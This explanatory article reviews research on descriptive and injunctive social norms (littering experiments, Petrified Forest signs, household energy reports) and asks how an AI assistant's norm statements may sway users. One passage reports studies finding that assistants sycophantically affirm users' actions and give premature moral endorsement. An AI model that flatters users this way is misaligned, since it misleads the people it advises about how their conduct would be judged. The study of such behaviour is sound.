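# How AI statements about what people do and what is right change users' behaviour

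## What descriptive and injunctive norms are, and how an assistant states them

Social norms are the informal rules that a group lives by, such as waiting your turn in a queue, tipping the waiter or keeping your voice down in a library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares them to a grammar, because they determine what is acceptable without anyone having designed them. They persist because people expect one another to follow them, so a statement about what other people do or think can sometimes change what its reader does. Universities, hotels and energy researchers have put such statements on posters, door cards and bills for decades.

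A norm statement tells someone what other people do or approve of. AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, now write norm statements too. When someone asks whether it is all right to skip a cousin's wedding, or to leave some cash income off a tax return, the assistant may say that most people do this, that nobody would blame them, or that the law forbids it. Few experiments have tested directly whether an assistant's norm statements change what users go on to do. Much of the evidence comes from messages that humans wrote, or from more general AI advice.

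### Two kinds of norm

A descriptive norm is what people in a group do, or what someone believes they do. An injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of, or what someone believes they approve or disapprove of. This group is called the reference group. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) described the two as the "is" and the "ought" meanings of the word norm, and argued that earlier research had produced muddled results partly because it failed to distinguish them.

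People easily confuse the two norms because they usually match. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to AI use, gives the example of an online meeting where the descriptive norm is that everyone has the camera on. The injunctive norm depends on how colleagues would judge someone who switched it off. If they would mind, both norms favour keeping it on. The norms can conflict over litter. Nearly everyone disapproves of dropping it, yet the floor of a car park may show that plenty of drivers do. The mismatch can also be looser. Chung and Rimal (2016), in *Social Norms*, mention people who believe that most others recycle but feel little pressure to do it themselves, because nobody would know.

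Chung and Rimal also distinguish the perceived norm, which is how a person thinks the group behaves, from the collective norm, which is how the group actually behaves. A norm statement affects the perceived norm, and it can do so even if it is false.

### Attention, and an experiment in a car park

Cialdini and his co-authors proposed in their focus theory of normative conduct that a norm guides conduct mainly while a person is paying attention to it. They expected that when a descriptive and an injunctive norm are both present, people will follow whichever is more prominent at that moment.

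They tested it on 139 visitors returning to their cars in a hospital's multi-storey garage. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or strewn it with wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups, which set the descriptive norm. On the way to the car, each visitor met an accomplice, who either just walked past or dropped a handbill in plain view. Dropping the handbill drew attention to the state of the floor. Each visitor then found a large handbill about road safety under the windscreen wiper. There were no bins, so the driver had to take the handbill along or drop it. The percentages are the share of visitors who littered.

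| | Accomplice walked past | Accomplice dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 14% | 6% |
| Littered floor | 32% | 54% |

Simple imitation would explain the second row but not the first, where visitors who saw someone litter littered less. Focus theory predicts this, because the lone handbill made it obvious that nobody else had dropped one. However, although the interaction was significant, neither the rise from 32% to 54% nor the fall from 14% to 6% was significant by itself, and only 55 of the 139 visitors saw the accomplice drop anything. A larger study by the same team, with 484 residents of a student dormitory, gave a clearer result. In that study, 10.7% littered when the floor was clean, 3.6% when a single watermelon rind lay on it, and 26.7% when litter was everywhere.

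A later replication attempt did not support that counterintuitive part. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2021 attempt by Bergquist and colleagues as mixed. People again littered less in clean places, but the effect of a single piece of litter was the reverse of the original finding. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021), in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing*, replied that the new results fit poorly with much other research on norms. The broader claim about attention has more support. Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, found in three experiments with 552 adults that people followed the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to norms.

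The 1990 team also tested what happens when the two norms conflict. The idea came from a windy day when their litter blew against a wall in a neat line, as if swept, and almost nobody littered. They returned to the garage and tested 127 new visitors, with the litter either loose or swept into three piles, a hint that somebody disapproved of it. When the accomplice drew attention to the floor, 45% littered among loose litter and 18% among the piles. When he did not, the figures were 33% and 29%. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* reports later experiments in which attention to the injunctive norm reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, while attention to the descriptive norm had a much less general effect.

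A statement that draws attention to what people do helps only where most of them already behave well. Elsewhere, it may increase the conduct it was meant to reduce. But the visitors in the garage saw the state of the floor rather than reading a statement about it, so the experiment is evidence about norms and only indirectly about norm statements.

### How a norm statement can change conduct

The simplest way a descriptive norm influences people is by giving them information about what is sensible. Cialdini and colleagues put the reasoning as "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." This shortcut is often a good one, and people use it even for morally neutral choices such as which product to buy. The norm can shift behaviour in either direction. A household that learns it uses less electricity than its neighbours may start to use more, which is called the boomerang effect.

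A second route is through approval and blame, as people comply because they expect praise, or fear disapproval, from others whose opinion matters to them. Chung and Rimal illustrate how this differs from the informational route with two classic experiments. Muzafer Sherif asked people how far a stationary dot of light in a dark room seemed to move. Groups converged on a shared estimate, and members kept to it when they were later alone. Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines while the rest of the group deliberately called out wrong answers. Many went along, but they returned to their own judgement without the group. Conversations with an assistant are usually private, which should favour the informational route, at least for acts that nobody else will see, although guilt can partly substitute for other people's disapproval.

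The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes a third route, willingness to comply if others do. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm by three things:

- Empirical expectations: a person believes that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group conforms.
- Normative expectations: the person believes that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks people ought to conform, and may punish those who do not.
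- A conditional preference: the person prefers to conform on condition of holding both expectations.

The first expectation is a belief about a descriptive norm, and the second is a belief about an injunctive norm. Neither requires the person to like the norm. What counts as "sufficiently large" varies from person to person, so a statement that 70% of people pay their dues should influence those who thought the share was lower and who need a share below 70%, but not someone who needs 90%.

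Bicchieri uses game theory to show why the condition matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the best outcome for either is to defect while the other cooperates. News that the other person will cooperate therefore only makes defection more tempting. If there is a norm of cooperation and people punish violations, mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome and defecting on a cooperator drops to third, so the same news becomes a reason to cooperate. One reader can therefore take "most people pay" as reassurance that he is not a fool for paying, while another can conclude that the public services will be there whether he pays or not.

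She also treats legal and moral norms as separate kinds of rule. A legal norm is an explicit rule that a state sets, with formal penalties. A moral norm, for her, is one that people hold to regardless of what others do. Someone who hasn't paid their dues can reasonably give the excuse that nobody pays, but soldiers who killed prisoners cannot defend themselves by saying that fellow soldiers did the same. If she is right, norm statements should influence whether people pay dues more than whether they act cruelly.

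### From "common" to "approved"

When people are told what others do, they may also infer what others approve of. In 2024 Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues measured the strength of this inference in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, which reports six online studies with 2,671 participants. The studies tested actual norm statements, but these were written by researchers rather than an AI.

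Participants read short scenarios about conventional behaviour (talking in a library), fairness (cheating on a test), harm (stealing a co-worker's lunch) or personal preference (socks with sandals). In the five main studies, they rated each act on 100-point scales and answered trivia questions as a distraction. They then reread the scenarios, with the added information that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were doing the act, and rated everything again. The pooled results below cover acts that people view negatively. Changes are in standard deviations (*d*), where 0.2 is by convention small and 0.8 large.

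| Rating | After "80% do it" | After "20% do it" |
|---|---|---|
| Would most people approve? | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral do others think it is? | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How likely would you be to do it? | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| How moral do you think it is? | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |

So participants readily concluded that people approve of common acts, but hardly changed their own moral views. The effect on intentions was smallest for harmful acts, and hearing that a harmful act was rare did not shift beliefs about approval. These results fit Bicchieri's account only in part, because beliefs about how others would judge harmful acts moved about as much as they did for unfair ones.

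The gap between the first row and the third is harder to reconcile with her theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's beliefs about what others think they should do often affect behaviour when their own moral beliefs do not. *A Social Norms Approach to Youth Social Media Design* (2026) also concludes from the research that perceived norms can change before behaviour does, while private attitudes stay the same. On that view, a shift of 0.81 in perceived approval should matter a good deal, yet stated intentions barely moved. Few people may be willing to say that they would steal a lunch, whatever the statistics, and a single sentence about strangers in a story is a weak stimulus. Deutchman and colleagues did not observe actual behaviour, so their results cannot settle why intentions moved so little or whether behaviour would have changed.

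### The sentences an assistant writes

Norm statements in an assistant's replies take several forms, and some are hard to place.

| Wording | Kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "About 80% of employees do this" | Descriptive | Where the figure comes from |
| "Most people do this" | Descriptive | Which people, and how many |
| "That is completely normal" | Descriptive on its face, injunctive by implication | Whether "normal" means frequent or acceptable |
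| "You did nothing wrong" | Moral verdict, close to injunctive | Whose standard applies |
| "The law requires it" | Legal rule, close to injunctive | Whether people obey it or agree with it |

A statement about "most people" can be descriptive or injunctive, depending on its verb. "Most people would be annoyed by that" is injunctive. "Completely normal" can mean that something is common or that it is acceptable, and the results of Deutchman and colleagues suggest that many users will hear approval in it even when the assistant knows, at most, how common the behaviour is. "You did nothing wrong" is a verdict that mentions no group, and it becomes a norm statement only when the user takes it as a sign of how other people would judge the act. It can also influence the user through deference, which is adopting a view because of who or what stated it, without weighing the reasons. A statement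 of law reports what a state requires, and a user may know that many of their neighbours ignore the rule.

No study in this literature counts how often assistants use each phrase, but some measure a related behaviour called sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or approve of the user regardless of merit. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared replies from eleven assistants with human answers to requests for personal advice, and found that the assistants affirmed the user's actions 47% more often. The human answers came from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, so they probably reflect American norms. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related study, points out that such requests are usually open-ended and state no belief that anyone could check, which makes unearned approval hard to spot. *From Preference Data to Personalization*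 (2026) classifies sycophantic replies and includes a category for "premature moral endorsement", in which the assistant approves of a stance to please the user and skips over what is difficult about it.

### How a reply differs from a sign or a letter

An assistant's reply reaches someone who asked, whereas a sign reaches whoever walks past, at a moment its author chose. Under focus theory this difference is considerable, because a person who types "was that wrong of me?" is already attending to the norm. They are probably also unsure, and *Would I regret being different?* describes norms as especially influential when the right behaviour is ambiguous.

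The assistant's reply also addresses the user's own case, as the user described it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* lists the habit of relying on one-sided accounts of people who are not there to respond. The user can also continue the exchange by asking who "most people" are, which nobody can ask a poster, or by objecting until the assistant gives way.

An assistant that writes "most people" usually doesn't say which people, though the choice of group can affect how much a descriptive norm changes behaviour. *To make people save energy tell them what others do* (Graffeo, Ritov and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known experiment with hotel signs. A plain appeal to help the environment led 35.1% of guests to reuse their towels, against 44.1% for a sign reporting that 75% of other guests did so. In a second experiment, the rate reached 49.3% when the sign described guests who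 had stayed in the same room, while signs about guests in general, citizens, or men and women averaged 42.8%. In their own study, which measured only intentions, Graffeo and colleagues asked students in Jerusalem to imagine an energy bill that compared them with another household. The comparison worked best when the household was in their own neighbourhood and had no names or photograph attached. When an assistant doesn't specify the group, the user has to supply it, and may well picture people like themselves.

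## Stolen wood in Petrified Forest: signs saying that many people break a rule

Managers of Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona long worried about visitors stealing pieces of its fossil tree trunks. Signs told new arrivals that thieves took 14 tons of wood a year, "mostly a small piece at a time". The psychologist Robert Cialdini suspected, in line with his focus theory, that such signs encouraged theft by drawing attention to how common it was. His experiment in the park has become a textbook example of backfire, in which a message increases the conduct it was meant to reduce, but the original papers support a narrower claim. Those papers and the research that followed concern norm statements written by people, so they apply to AI assistants only by analogy.

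### Four signs and 1,140 pieces of wood

*Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (Cialdini, 2003) described two of the signs, and *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) reported the full experiment, which had four. On weekends over five weeks, the researchers put a sign at the start of each of three paths and laid 20 marked pieces of petrified wood along the way. The wood came from the park's "conscience pile", a heap of stolen pieces that remorseful visitors had posted back. After two hours a researcher counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. The study covered 2,655 visitors. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

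| Main wording | Norm | Picture | Pieces taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | Descriptive, negative | Three visitors taking wood | 7.92% (19 of 240) |
| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" | Descriptive, positive | Three visitors admiring and photographing wood | 5.00% (15 of 300) |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | Injunctive, positive | One visitor admiring and photographing wood | 5.33% (16 of 300) |
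| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | Injunctive, negative | One visitor stealing wood, hand crossed out in red | 1.67% (5 of 300) |

Theft was significantly lower under "please don't remove" than under the other three signs combined (1.67% against 5.95%), and significantly higher under "many past visitors" than under the other three (7.92% against 4.00%). But theft did not differ significantly between the two descriptive signs (*p* = 0.166). The tests treat each piece of wood as an independent case, but one family could take several, so the evidence is probably weaker than the *p*-values indicate.

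Neither paper reports a condition with no sign, but retellings often include one. A Macmillan textbook caption states that visitors took more wood than when there was no sign, and Isegoria's blog post *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood* (2009) draws on the popular book *Yes!*, which gives a no-sign figure of 2.92%. If the researchers collected such data, they left it out of both papers. The published results show that theft was much higher with the "many past visitors" sign than with a blunt request. They cannot show that it was higher than with no sign, even though the 2006 abstract refers to messages that "increase theft". Visitors had probably also seen the park's own sign about the 14 tons before they reached the paths.

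A sister experiment did include the missing condition. Patricia Winter, one of Cialdini's co-authors, tested the same four kinds of wording on trails among California's giant sequoias, where the aim was to keep hikers on the path. Winter (2006), in *The impact of normative message types on off-trail hiking*, also observed hikers who saw only the park's usual signs. Land and Water Partnership's *Shaping Pro-Environment Behaviors* gives the figures, from 2,838 observations:

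- 5.1% left the trail when the added sign asked them not to.
- 18.7% left it when the sign said that many past visitors had done so.
- 30.9% left it when there was no added sign.

"Many past visitors" was again the least effective of the four messages, but it didn't backfire, since hikers who read it strayed less than hikers who read nothing extra. A sign saying that many people break a rule also reminds readers that the rule exists, and on those trails the reminder may have had more influence than the information that others break it.

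### Why a warning can encourage theft

Cialdini's explanation is that a complaint about a common offence also tells people that the offence is common. A visitor who had never thought of taking wood learns that ordinary visitors do, apparently without much trouble. They may also conclude that other people don't mind, the inference Deutchman and colleagues measured in their scenarios. And a visitor who would gladly leave the wood alone as long as everybody else did learns that many others take it.

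Negative wording should strengthen a sign's effect because it attracts attention. When Cialdini and colleagues showed the signs to 72 students, the negative versions made them think more about the sign's subject, which was either what visitors do or what people approve of. The researchers therefore expected negative wording to help an injunctive sign and hurt a descriptive one, and the overall pattern of thefts fitted that prediction.

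*Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park* (1998), a Virginia Tech thesis, reports interviews with visitors as well as counts of thefts. Most thieves understood the anti-theft messages but thought they applied to larger pieces, and their main excuse was that their own piece was too small to matter. Telling visitors that the park loses tons of wood, a small piece at a time, does little to counter that excuse and might even support it.

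The thesis also found that 2.1% of visitors stole wood when no new intervention was in place. A new sign reduced this to about 1.4%. The sign said that 99% of people do not steal, asked visitors not to take even one small piece, and gave the minimum fine. Because it combined these three messages, nobody can tell how much the descriptive norm contributed. A signed pledge and a uniformed volunteer each worked as well as the sign.

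So most visitors did not steal wood, and Cialdini and colleagues pointed out that the park could have truthfully called thieves a tiny minority. Park managers still kept their signs after the experiment, because visitors had told rangers that hearing about heavy theft would make them less likely to steal. The signs came down later. Arizona Public Radio (2018) reported that park staff retook 200 photographs dating back to the 1880s and found that visitors had barely disturbed the wood.

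Another limit of the experiment is that the two injunctive signs asked visitors to do something, whereas the two descriptive signs did not. The wording "please don't remove" also didn't say that anyone disapproved of theft. Schorn (2024), in *Why should I when no one else does*, argues that an appeal with no reference group should not count as an injunctive norm message, because it may work through a sense of moral obligation instead. On that reading, the most effective sign was a polite instruction, and the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of statements such as "most visitors disapprove of this".

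### When the good behaviour is rare

Schorn reviewed 54 studies of messages promoting green behaviour that fewer than half of the reference group practised. The review leaves out negatively worded messages like the park's and covers messages that point to the minority who practise the behaviour. For example, "A quarter of guests reuse their towels" presents reuse positively, but it also implies that most guests don't reuse theirs.

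Such messages mostly failed to help, and a few did harm. In one field study, Berger displayed the actual share of customers using reusable cups and updated it every week. Where the sign began at 41%, use rose from 40.9% to 71.1%. Where it began at 22%, use fell from 21.3% to 5.5%, and later to 1.9%. The weekly updates may have amplified small changes, with each change leading to more of the same. But because the figures were real, the two groups of customers already differed before any sign went up, so the number on the sign may not explain the whole gap.

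Other studies had mixed results. Signs saying that a minority of customers chose sustainable seafood reduced its sales in German supermarkets but had no clear effect in Norway. A message that 35% of people were eating less red meat lowered intentions to do the same, but the same figure for flu jabs left intentions to get one unchanged. Kácha and van der Linden found that a figure of 17% was less effective than one of 83%, except when they had first asked participants about their own sense of moral obligation. If that holds more widely, users who ask an assistant whether something is wrong may be partly protected from the effect of low figures, because they have already started to think about obligation. However, Schorn's own experiments with Wirth found that the effect did not depend on people's personal standards.

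Researchers have tried two main remedies. The first is a dynamic norm, a statement about how behaviour is changing. Sparkman and Walton told some people that 30% make an effort to eat less meat, and told others that 30% had started to do so over the previous five years. The second group was more interested in eating less meat, though neither group differed significantly from people who saw no message. Mortensen and colleagues found that people used less water when told that 48% conserved it, up from 37%, than when told only the 48% figure. In a study by Loschelder and colleagues, a message with the phrase "more and more people" worked better than either the static figure or no figure.

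Later attempts have been less successful. Aldoh and colleagues repeated the meat study in modified form and found no effect. A Swiss message reporting a rise from 40% to 60%, by then a majority, worked no better than no message. In another experiment, the dynamic wording worked better than the static one when a researcher delivered it, but not when a company representative or a vegan activist did. Schorn concludes that dynamic norms are safer than static minority figures, but have less of an advantage over no message at all. An assistant that has only a discouraging statistic might therefore do just as well to leave it out.

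The second remedy is to add an injunctive norm, for example that most people approve of saving energy even if few do it. Smith and colleagues found the strongest intentions when 82% of people saved energy and 85% approved, and weaker ones when the two figures conflicted. That suggests a gap between what people approve of and what they do puts others off. But Schorn and Wirth combined 80% approval with only 10% practice and found no such effect, and in a study of organ donation the mismatch produced more registrations than either figure alone. The evidence doesn't settle whether to mention the gap. Stating only that most people approve looks safer, since without the low figure it can also raise people's estimates of how many others act.

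### Who the "many" are

All of this assumes that people move towards what others do, but Rand and Yoeli (2024), in *Descriptive norms can “backfire” in hyper-polarized contexts*, found a case where they moved away. In 2022, when wearing masks against COVID-19 had become a sign of political loyalty in the United States, they asked Joe Biden's supporters how often they planned to wear one indoors. Some first read that 9 out of 10 Trump supporters in an earlier study had said they never would.

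Those participants planned to wear masks more often than people who read nothing. The effect was small but appeared in three studies with 1,583, 990 and 1,088 participants (*d* = 0.16, 0.18 and 0.22). In the first study, reading the same about 9 out of 10 Americans, or 9 out of 10 Biden supporters, made no difference. Rand and Yoeli call the result a backfire because people moved away from the stated norm, although the change was an improvement for public health.

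In their third study, they looked for the reason. Among people who had read about Trump supporters, 40.8% expected their own side (other Biden supporters and their friends and family) to view going without a mask at least slightly negatively, compared with 30.6% of those who had not. So people seem to have treated a descriptive norm, what their opponents do, as a sign of an injunctive norm, what their own side disapproves of. Strength of party loyalty made no significant difference, which counts against the simpler idea that people reject whatever their opponents do.

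The fourth study tested honesty with real money. Participants flipped a virtual coin and earned 30 cents if they reported heads. The researchers had rigged the first flip to land on tails, so anyone reporting heads had either lied or flipped again against the rules. Among 642 Biden supporters, 13.3% reported heads, compared with 19.6% when they had read that 9 out of 10 Trump supporters got heads. They followed the opposing group's example, presumably because both sides hold much the same norm about lying. The equivalent statement about Biden supporters did not change how often Trump supporters reported heads.

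The comparison is imperfect because the mask studies measured intentions while the coin study measured behaviour, and because going unmasked puts other people at risk in a way that lying for 30 cents does not. Rand and Yoeli also built their statistics by picking ten unrepresentative respondents, and participants may have doubted those statistics. Even so, the mask results show that the same sentence about the same act can have different effects depending on whose behaviour it describes.

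### One reply in three wordings

Suppose a nature reserve requires dogs to be on a lead during the nesting season, but many owners ignore the rule. A user asks an assistant whether it matters if their dog runs free. Each reply below starts with the rule and the reason for it. The predicted effects are inferred from the experiments above, and nobody has tested these replies.

| Version | What the assistant adds | Predicted effect (inference) |
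|---|---|---|
| Negative descriptive | "Sadly, many owners ignore this." | The weakest of the three. It may make letting the dog loose feel normal, though it could still work better than never mentioning the rule. |
| Injunctive | "Most visitors disapprove of loose dogs in nesting season, so please keep yours on the lead." | The most likely to keep the dog on the lead, partly because it makes a direct request. |
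| Dynamic | "More and more owners are keeping their dogs on the lead." | Safer than the first version, but perhaps no better than the rule and the reason alone. |

The first prediction could reverse if loose dogs had become a partisan issue and the user disliked the owners. The coin-flip result suggests that even disliked owners would set a bad example if both sides condemn the offence. The second and third versions also depend on what visitors think and how owners' habits are changing, which an assistant may not know. Without those facts, it can still state the rule, give the reason and make a plain request, which is close to the wording that worked best in both parks.

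## Household energy reports: comparing people with their neighbours

The signs in Petrified Forest gave every visitor the same message, but a home energy report compares a household's consumption with the average for its neighbours, so some readers learn that they use more than most and others that they use less. Households that use less are at risk of the boomerang effect. Most of the trials below test norm statements without any AI. Only the last ones use language models, mainly to write advice.

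### Faces on door hangers

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, studied 290 households in San Marcos, California. The local utility refused to share its data, so the researchers read the meters themselves (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2018). After a baseline period of up to two weeks, they left two messages on each door, a week apart. Each message gave the household's daily electricity use, the neighbourhood average for the same period and tips on saving energy. For a random half of the households, the researchers also drew a face, smiling if the household had used less than average and frowning if it had used more. The average is a descriptive norm, and the face adds an injunctive one.

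| Household and message | Before (kWh a day) | A week later | Change | Longer-term change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High users, average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 | −1.03 (not significant) |
| Low users, average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| High users, average and frown | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 | −1.23 |
| Low users, average and smile | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 (not significant) | +0.10 (not significant) |

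The last column covers the three weeks after the second message and leaves out 41 households that had moved from one side of the average to the other. Low users who saw only the average used about 9% more electricity, while those who also got a smiley face hardly changed their use.

### A simple model of the pull

Let *x* be a household's use, *m* the stated average and *b* the share of the gap that the household closes after reading the message. Its new use, *x'*, is then:

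x' = x + b(m − x)

If *b* is 0, the message has no effect, and if *b* is 1, every household ends up at the average. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and four households use 9, 11, 15 and 25 kWh a day, an average of 15.

| Use before | Gap to the average | Change | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +6 | +1.2 | 10.2 |
| 11 | +4 | +0.8 | 11.8 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 25 | −10 | −2.0 | 23.0 |

The new average is still 15. When *m* is the true average, the gaps above and below it cancel out, so total use stays the same whatever *b* is, and the households only become more alike. Schultz and colleagues warned that a message could raise total use where more people are below the average than above it. That can't happen in this model, because the few heavy users are further from the average and cut back by enough to offset the increases among low users. It could happen if low users closed a larger share of their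 gap than high users did.

The San Marcos figures fit the model well. Average use was 15.03 kWh a day. Among households shown only that average, high users started 6.44 kWh above it and cut their use by 1.22, while low users started 4.65 below it and increased theirs by 0.89. Both groups closed 19% of the gap. Across these 143 households, average use fell by only about 0.05 kWh a day.

The same pattern could appear even if nobody had read the messages. A household with an unusually high reading may have had guests that week, and its next reading will probably be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it follows the same formula. If the spread of use stays constant and successive readings correlate at *r*, then *b* equals 1 − *r*, so a correlation of 0.81 would produce the whole 19%. The experiment had no group without a message, so it can't separate the influence of the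 norm from ordinary fluctuation.

### What approval changes

The comparison between households with and without a face is on firmer ground, because the researchers randomised it and regression to the mean should affect both halves alike. One way to represent approval is to subtract a constant, *a*:

x' = x + b(m − x) − a

With *b* still at 0.19, setting *a* to 0.65 kWh reproduces both results. The model then predicts that low users' consumption rises by 0.24 kWh instead of 0.89, and that high users' consumption falls by about 1.7 kWh instead of 1.1. On this reading, the face lowers everybody's use by the same amount, which for low users nearly offsets the pull of the average. Total use now falls too, with households that got a face cutting theirs by an average of 0.62 kWh a day, or about 4%. The data also fit another reading, in which a smile weakens the pull of the average (*b* falls to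 0.05) and a frown strengthens it (*b* rises to 0.31).

The results are also noisy. Schultz and colleagues tested whether each group had changed from its own baseline. They found a significant rise in energy use among low users who received no smiley face, and no significant rise among those who did. This does not show that the two groups differed from each other. Calculated from the published test statistics, the *p*-value is about 0.15 for the short-term gap of 0.65 kWh between them, and just under 0.05 for the longer-term gap of 0.88 kWh. The smiley face may well have prevented a rise in use, but the study is weaker evidence for this than its reputation suggests.

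### From one town to millions of homes

Two entrepreneurs turned the design into a business, Opower, which began sending printed reports in 2008. J-PAL's research summary *Opower* describes reports that compared each home with 100 neighbours of similar floor area and the same type of heating, and gave advice on saving energy. Opower at first randomised which of a utility's customers got the reports, so these trials have a control group, which the San Marcos study lacked.

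*Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed trials covering 600,000 households and estimated that the reports reduced energy use by an average of 2.0%. A short-run rise of 11 to 20% in the price of electricity would have about the same effect. The tenth of households that used the most energy saved 6.3%, while the tenth that used the least saved 0.3%. Because the reports also contained tips, these figures measure the effect of the whole letter, not just the norm statement.

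If households were only pulled toward their neighbours' average, the lightest users should have increased their use, but on average they did not. Opower's reports included a sign of approval, which may have prevented an increase on a large scale, as the smile did in San Marcos. But Allcott found that the category of approval a household received made no significant difference. A letter from the utility about saving energy may already make it clear that using less is approved.

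The savings depend on repetition. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that households cut their energy use within days of each of the first few reports, but that these early responses faded quickly. According to the 2018 reprise, the effect fell by half when the reports stopped. The reprise also describes a reanalysis by Costa and Kahn, which found that energy use rose among heavy users who were politically conservative and neither gave to environmental groups nor paid extra for renewable power. They may have associated saving energy with the other political side, as Biden's supporters did with going unmasked.

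### When the two norms point in opposite directions

A smile on a low user's report suggests that they should not use more energy, which conflicts with the comparison showing that people like them do. An Italian energy company combined both kinds of message in reports it emailed to about 418,000 customers, with about 46,000 others as controls. Each report compared the customer with the average neighbour and with the most efficient 15% of neighbours. Customers in that top 15% got three thumbs up, others who used less than the average got two, and everyone else got one along with the words "you can do better".

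The programme saved only about 0.35% in its first year. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers compared customers just on either side of each cut-off, who used nearly the same amount of electricity but got a different number of thumbs. A third thumb reduced use over the next three months by about 1.2% of the average customer's consumption. A second thumb made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that extra approval matters most to people whose neighbours' figures would otherwise encourage them to use more.

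They also randomised a sentence at the bottom of about 256,000 reports, telling some customers that more than 80% of customers take action to save energy (a descriptive norm) and others that more than 80% consider saving energy an important value (an injunctive norm). Neither sentence worked better overall. However, customers with three thumbs used less energy with the descriptive sentence than with the injunctive one, by about 1% of average consumption. These customers already had plenty of approval but lacked evidence that other people were trying too. Two descriptive norms, such as "your neighbours use more than you" and "most customers try to save", can therefore both be true and push the same household in opposite directions.

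### Gas bonuses in the German energy crisis

Tinnefeld, Kesternich and Werthschulte (2025), in *Do Energy-Saving Nudges Deliver During High-Price Periods*, looked for a boomerang effect when hardly anyone could have doubted that saving energy was socially approved. In the winter of 2022/23, after Russia's war against Ukraine had made gas scarce, 2,598 households joined a German energy provider's bonus scheme. They earned 5 cents for each kilowatt-hour they saved compared with previous years, up to €125, plus a shared bonus if the whole group did well. In December, participants who had sent in a meter reading were told how their savings compared with the group's average of 34%. The message contained no smiley face or other sign of approval.

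Of the 842 households that had saved more than average, 86.7% saved less in the second half of the winter. Of the 712 that had saved less than average, 39.7% then saved more. Tinnefeld and colleagues regard this as a boomerang effect, and *Not Every Nudge Works*, a summary from ZEW, one of the institutes involved, calls it particularly striking.

The evidence is weaker than that because the researchers did not randomise the comparison with other households. They did randomise a reminder about saving plans, but it had no significant effect in their main analysis. Good savers therefore already differed from poor savers before they read the comparison, and regression to the mean is again a possible explanation. Tinnefeld and colleagues argue against it because good savers changed more than poor savers did, whereas chance alone should affect both groups equally. They also argue that chance can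 explain little of the change, since households' gas use in the two previous billing periods correlated at 0.965.

Neither argument is conclusive. About 60% of the poor savers also saved less in the second half, perhaps because the shortage was easing. A general decline combined with regression to the mean would produce the same asymmetry. The high correlation is for yearly consumption, and the percentage saved over a couple of months can fluctuate much more. The bonus may also have contributed, because the median participant reached the €125 limit by the end and households that were far ahead in December had the least left to earn.

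### How common the boomerang is, and how large the average effect

The San Marcos and German messages that seemed to backfire gave only an average, and neither study had a comparable group that got no message. The Opower and Italian trials had large control groups and found no boomerang effect on average, but their reports also expressed approval. A large trial that randomly assigned people to see either a bare average or nothing, and reported results for low users separately, would settle whether a bare average leads low users to use more energy. Kuang, Delea and colleagues (2020) planned a systematic review of boomerang effects in *Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire*. They described the existing results as inconsistent and knew of no earlier review that had separated people by how they behaved before the message.

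The largest trials find the smallest average effects. Households' daily electricity use in San Marcos had a standard deviation of 7.10 kWh, so Allcott's 2% saving is only about 0.04 standard deviations. *Effectiveness and context dependency of social norm interventions* (Mundt, Batzke and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger effects from five small German field experiments with 1,163 people. The sign they tested showed a stick figure called Toni who is "cool and environmentally conscious" and takes only one paper towel. Variants of the sign reduced paper towel use in three washrooms and increased mask wearing in a bakery, with effects of 0.32 to 0.48 standard deviations, but had no effect on the use of plastic lids in a coffee shop. Taking one fewer paper towel is easier than cutting a household's electricity use for months. The washroom sign also told people directly to take one towel,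 and it described a single character rather than a group of people such as neighbours.

Publication bias probably accounts for some of the difference between small and large trials. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, and researchers and journals are less likely to publish those that don't reach it, so the published average is too high. The three significant short-term changes in San Marcos have *p*-values of roughly 0.015 to 0.035, close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that a slightly different sample could have changed what the article reported. Mundt and colleagues did publish their failure along with their successes.

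Opower's trials are less exposed to this problem, because the company randomised routinely instead of waiting for an interesting result. But they cover only utilities that chose to buy the reports, and those utilities' customers may be unusually receptive. The 2018 reprise puts Opower's savings at 2 to 5%, based partly on a TED talk. Allcott's 2% is the better figure for American households, and the Italian result suggests that savings can be much lower elsewhere.

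### When a language model writes the advice

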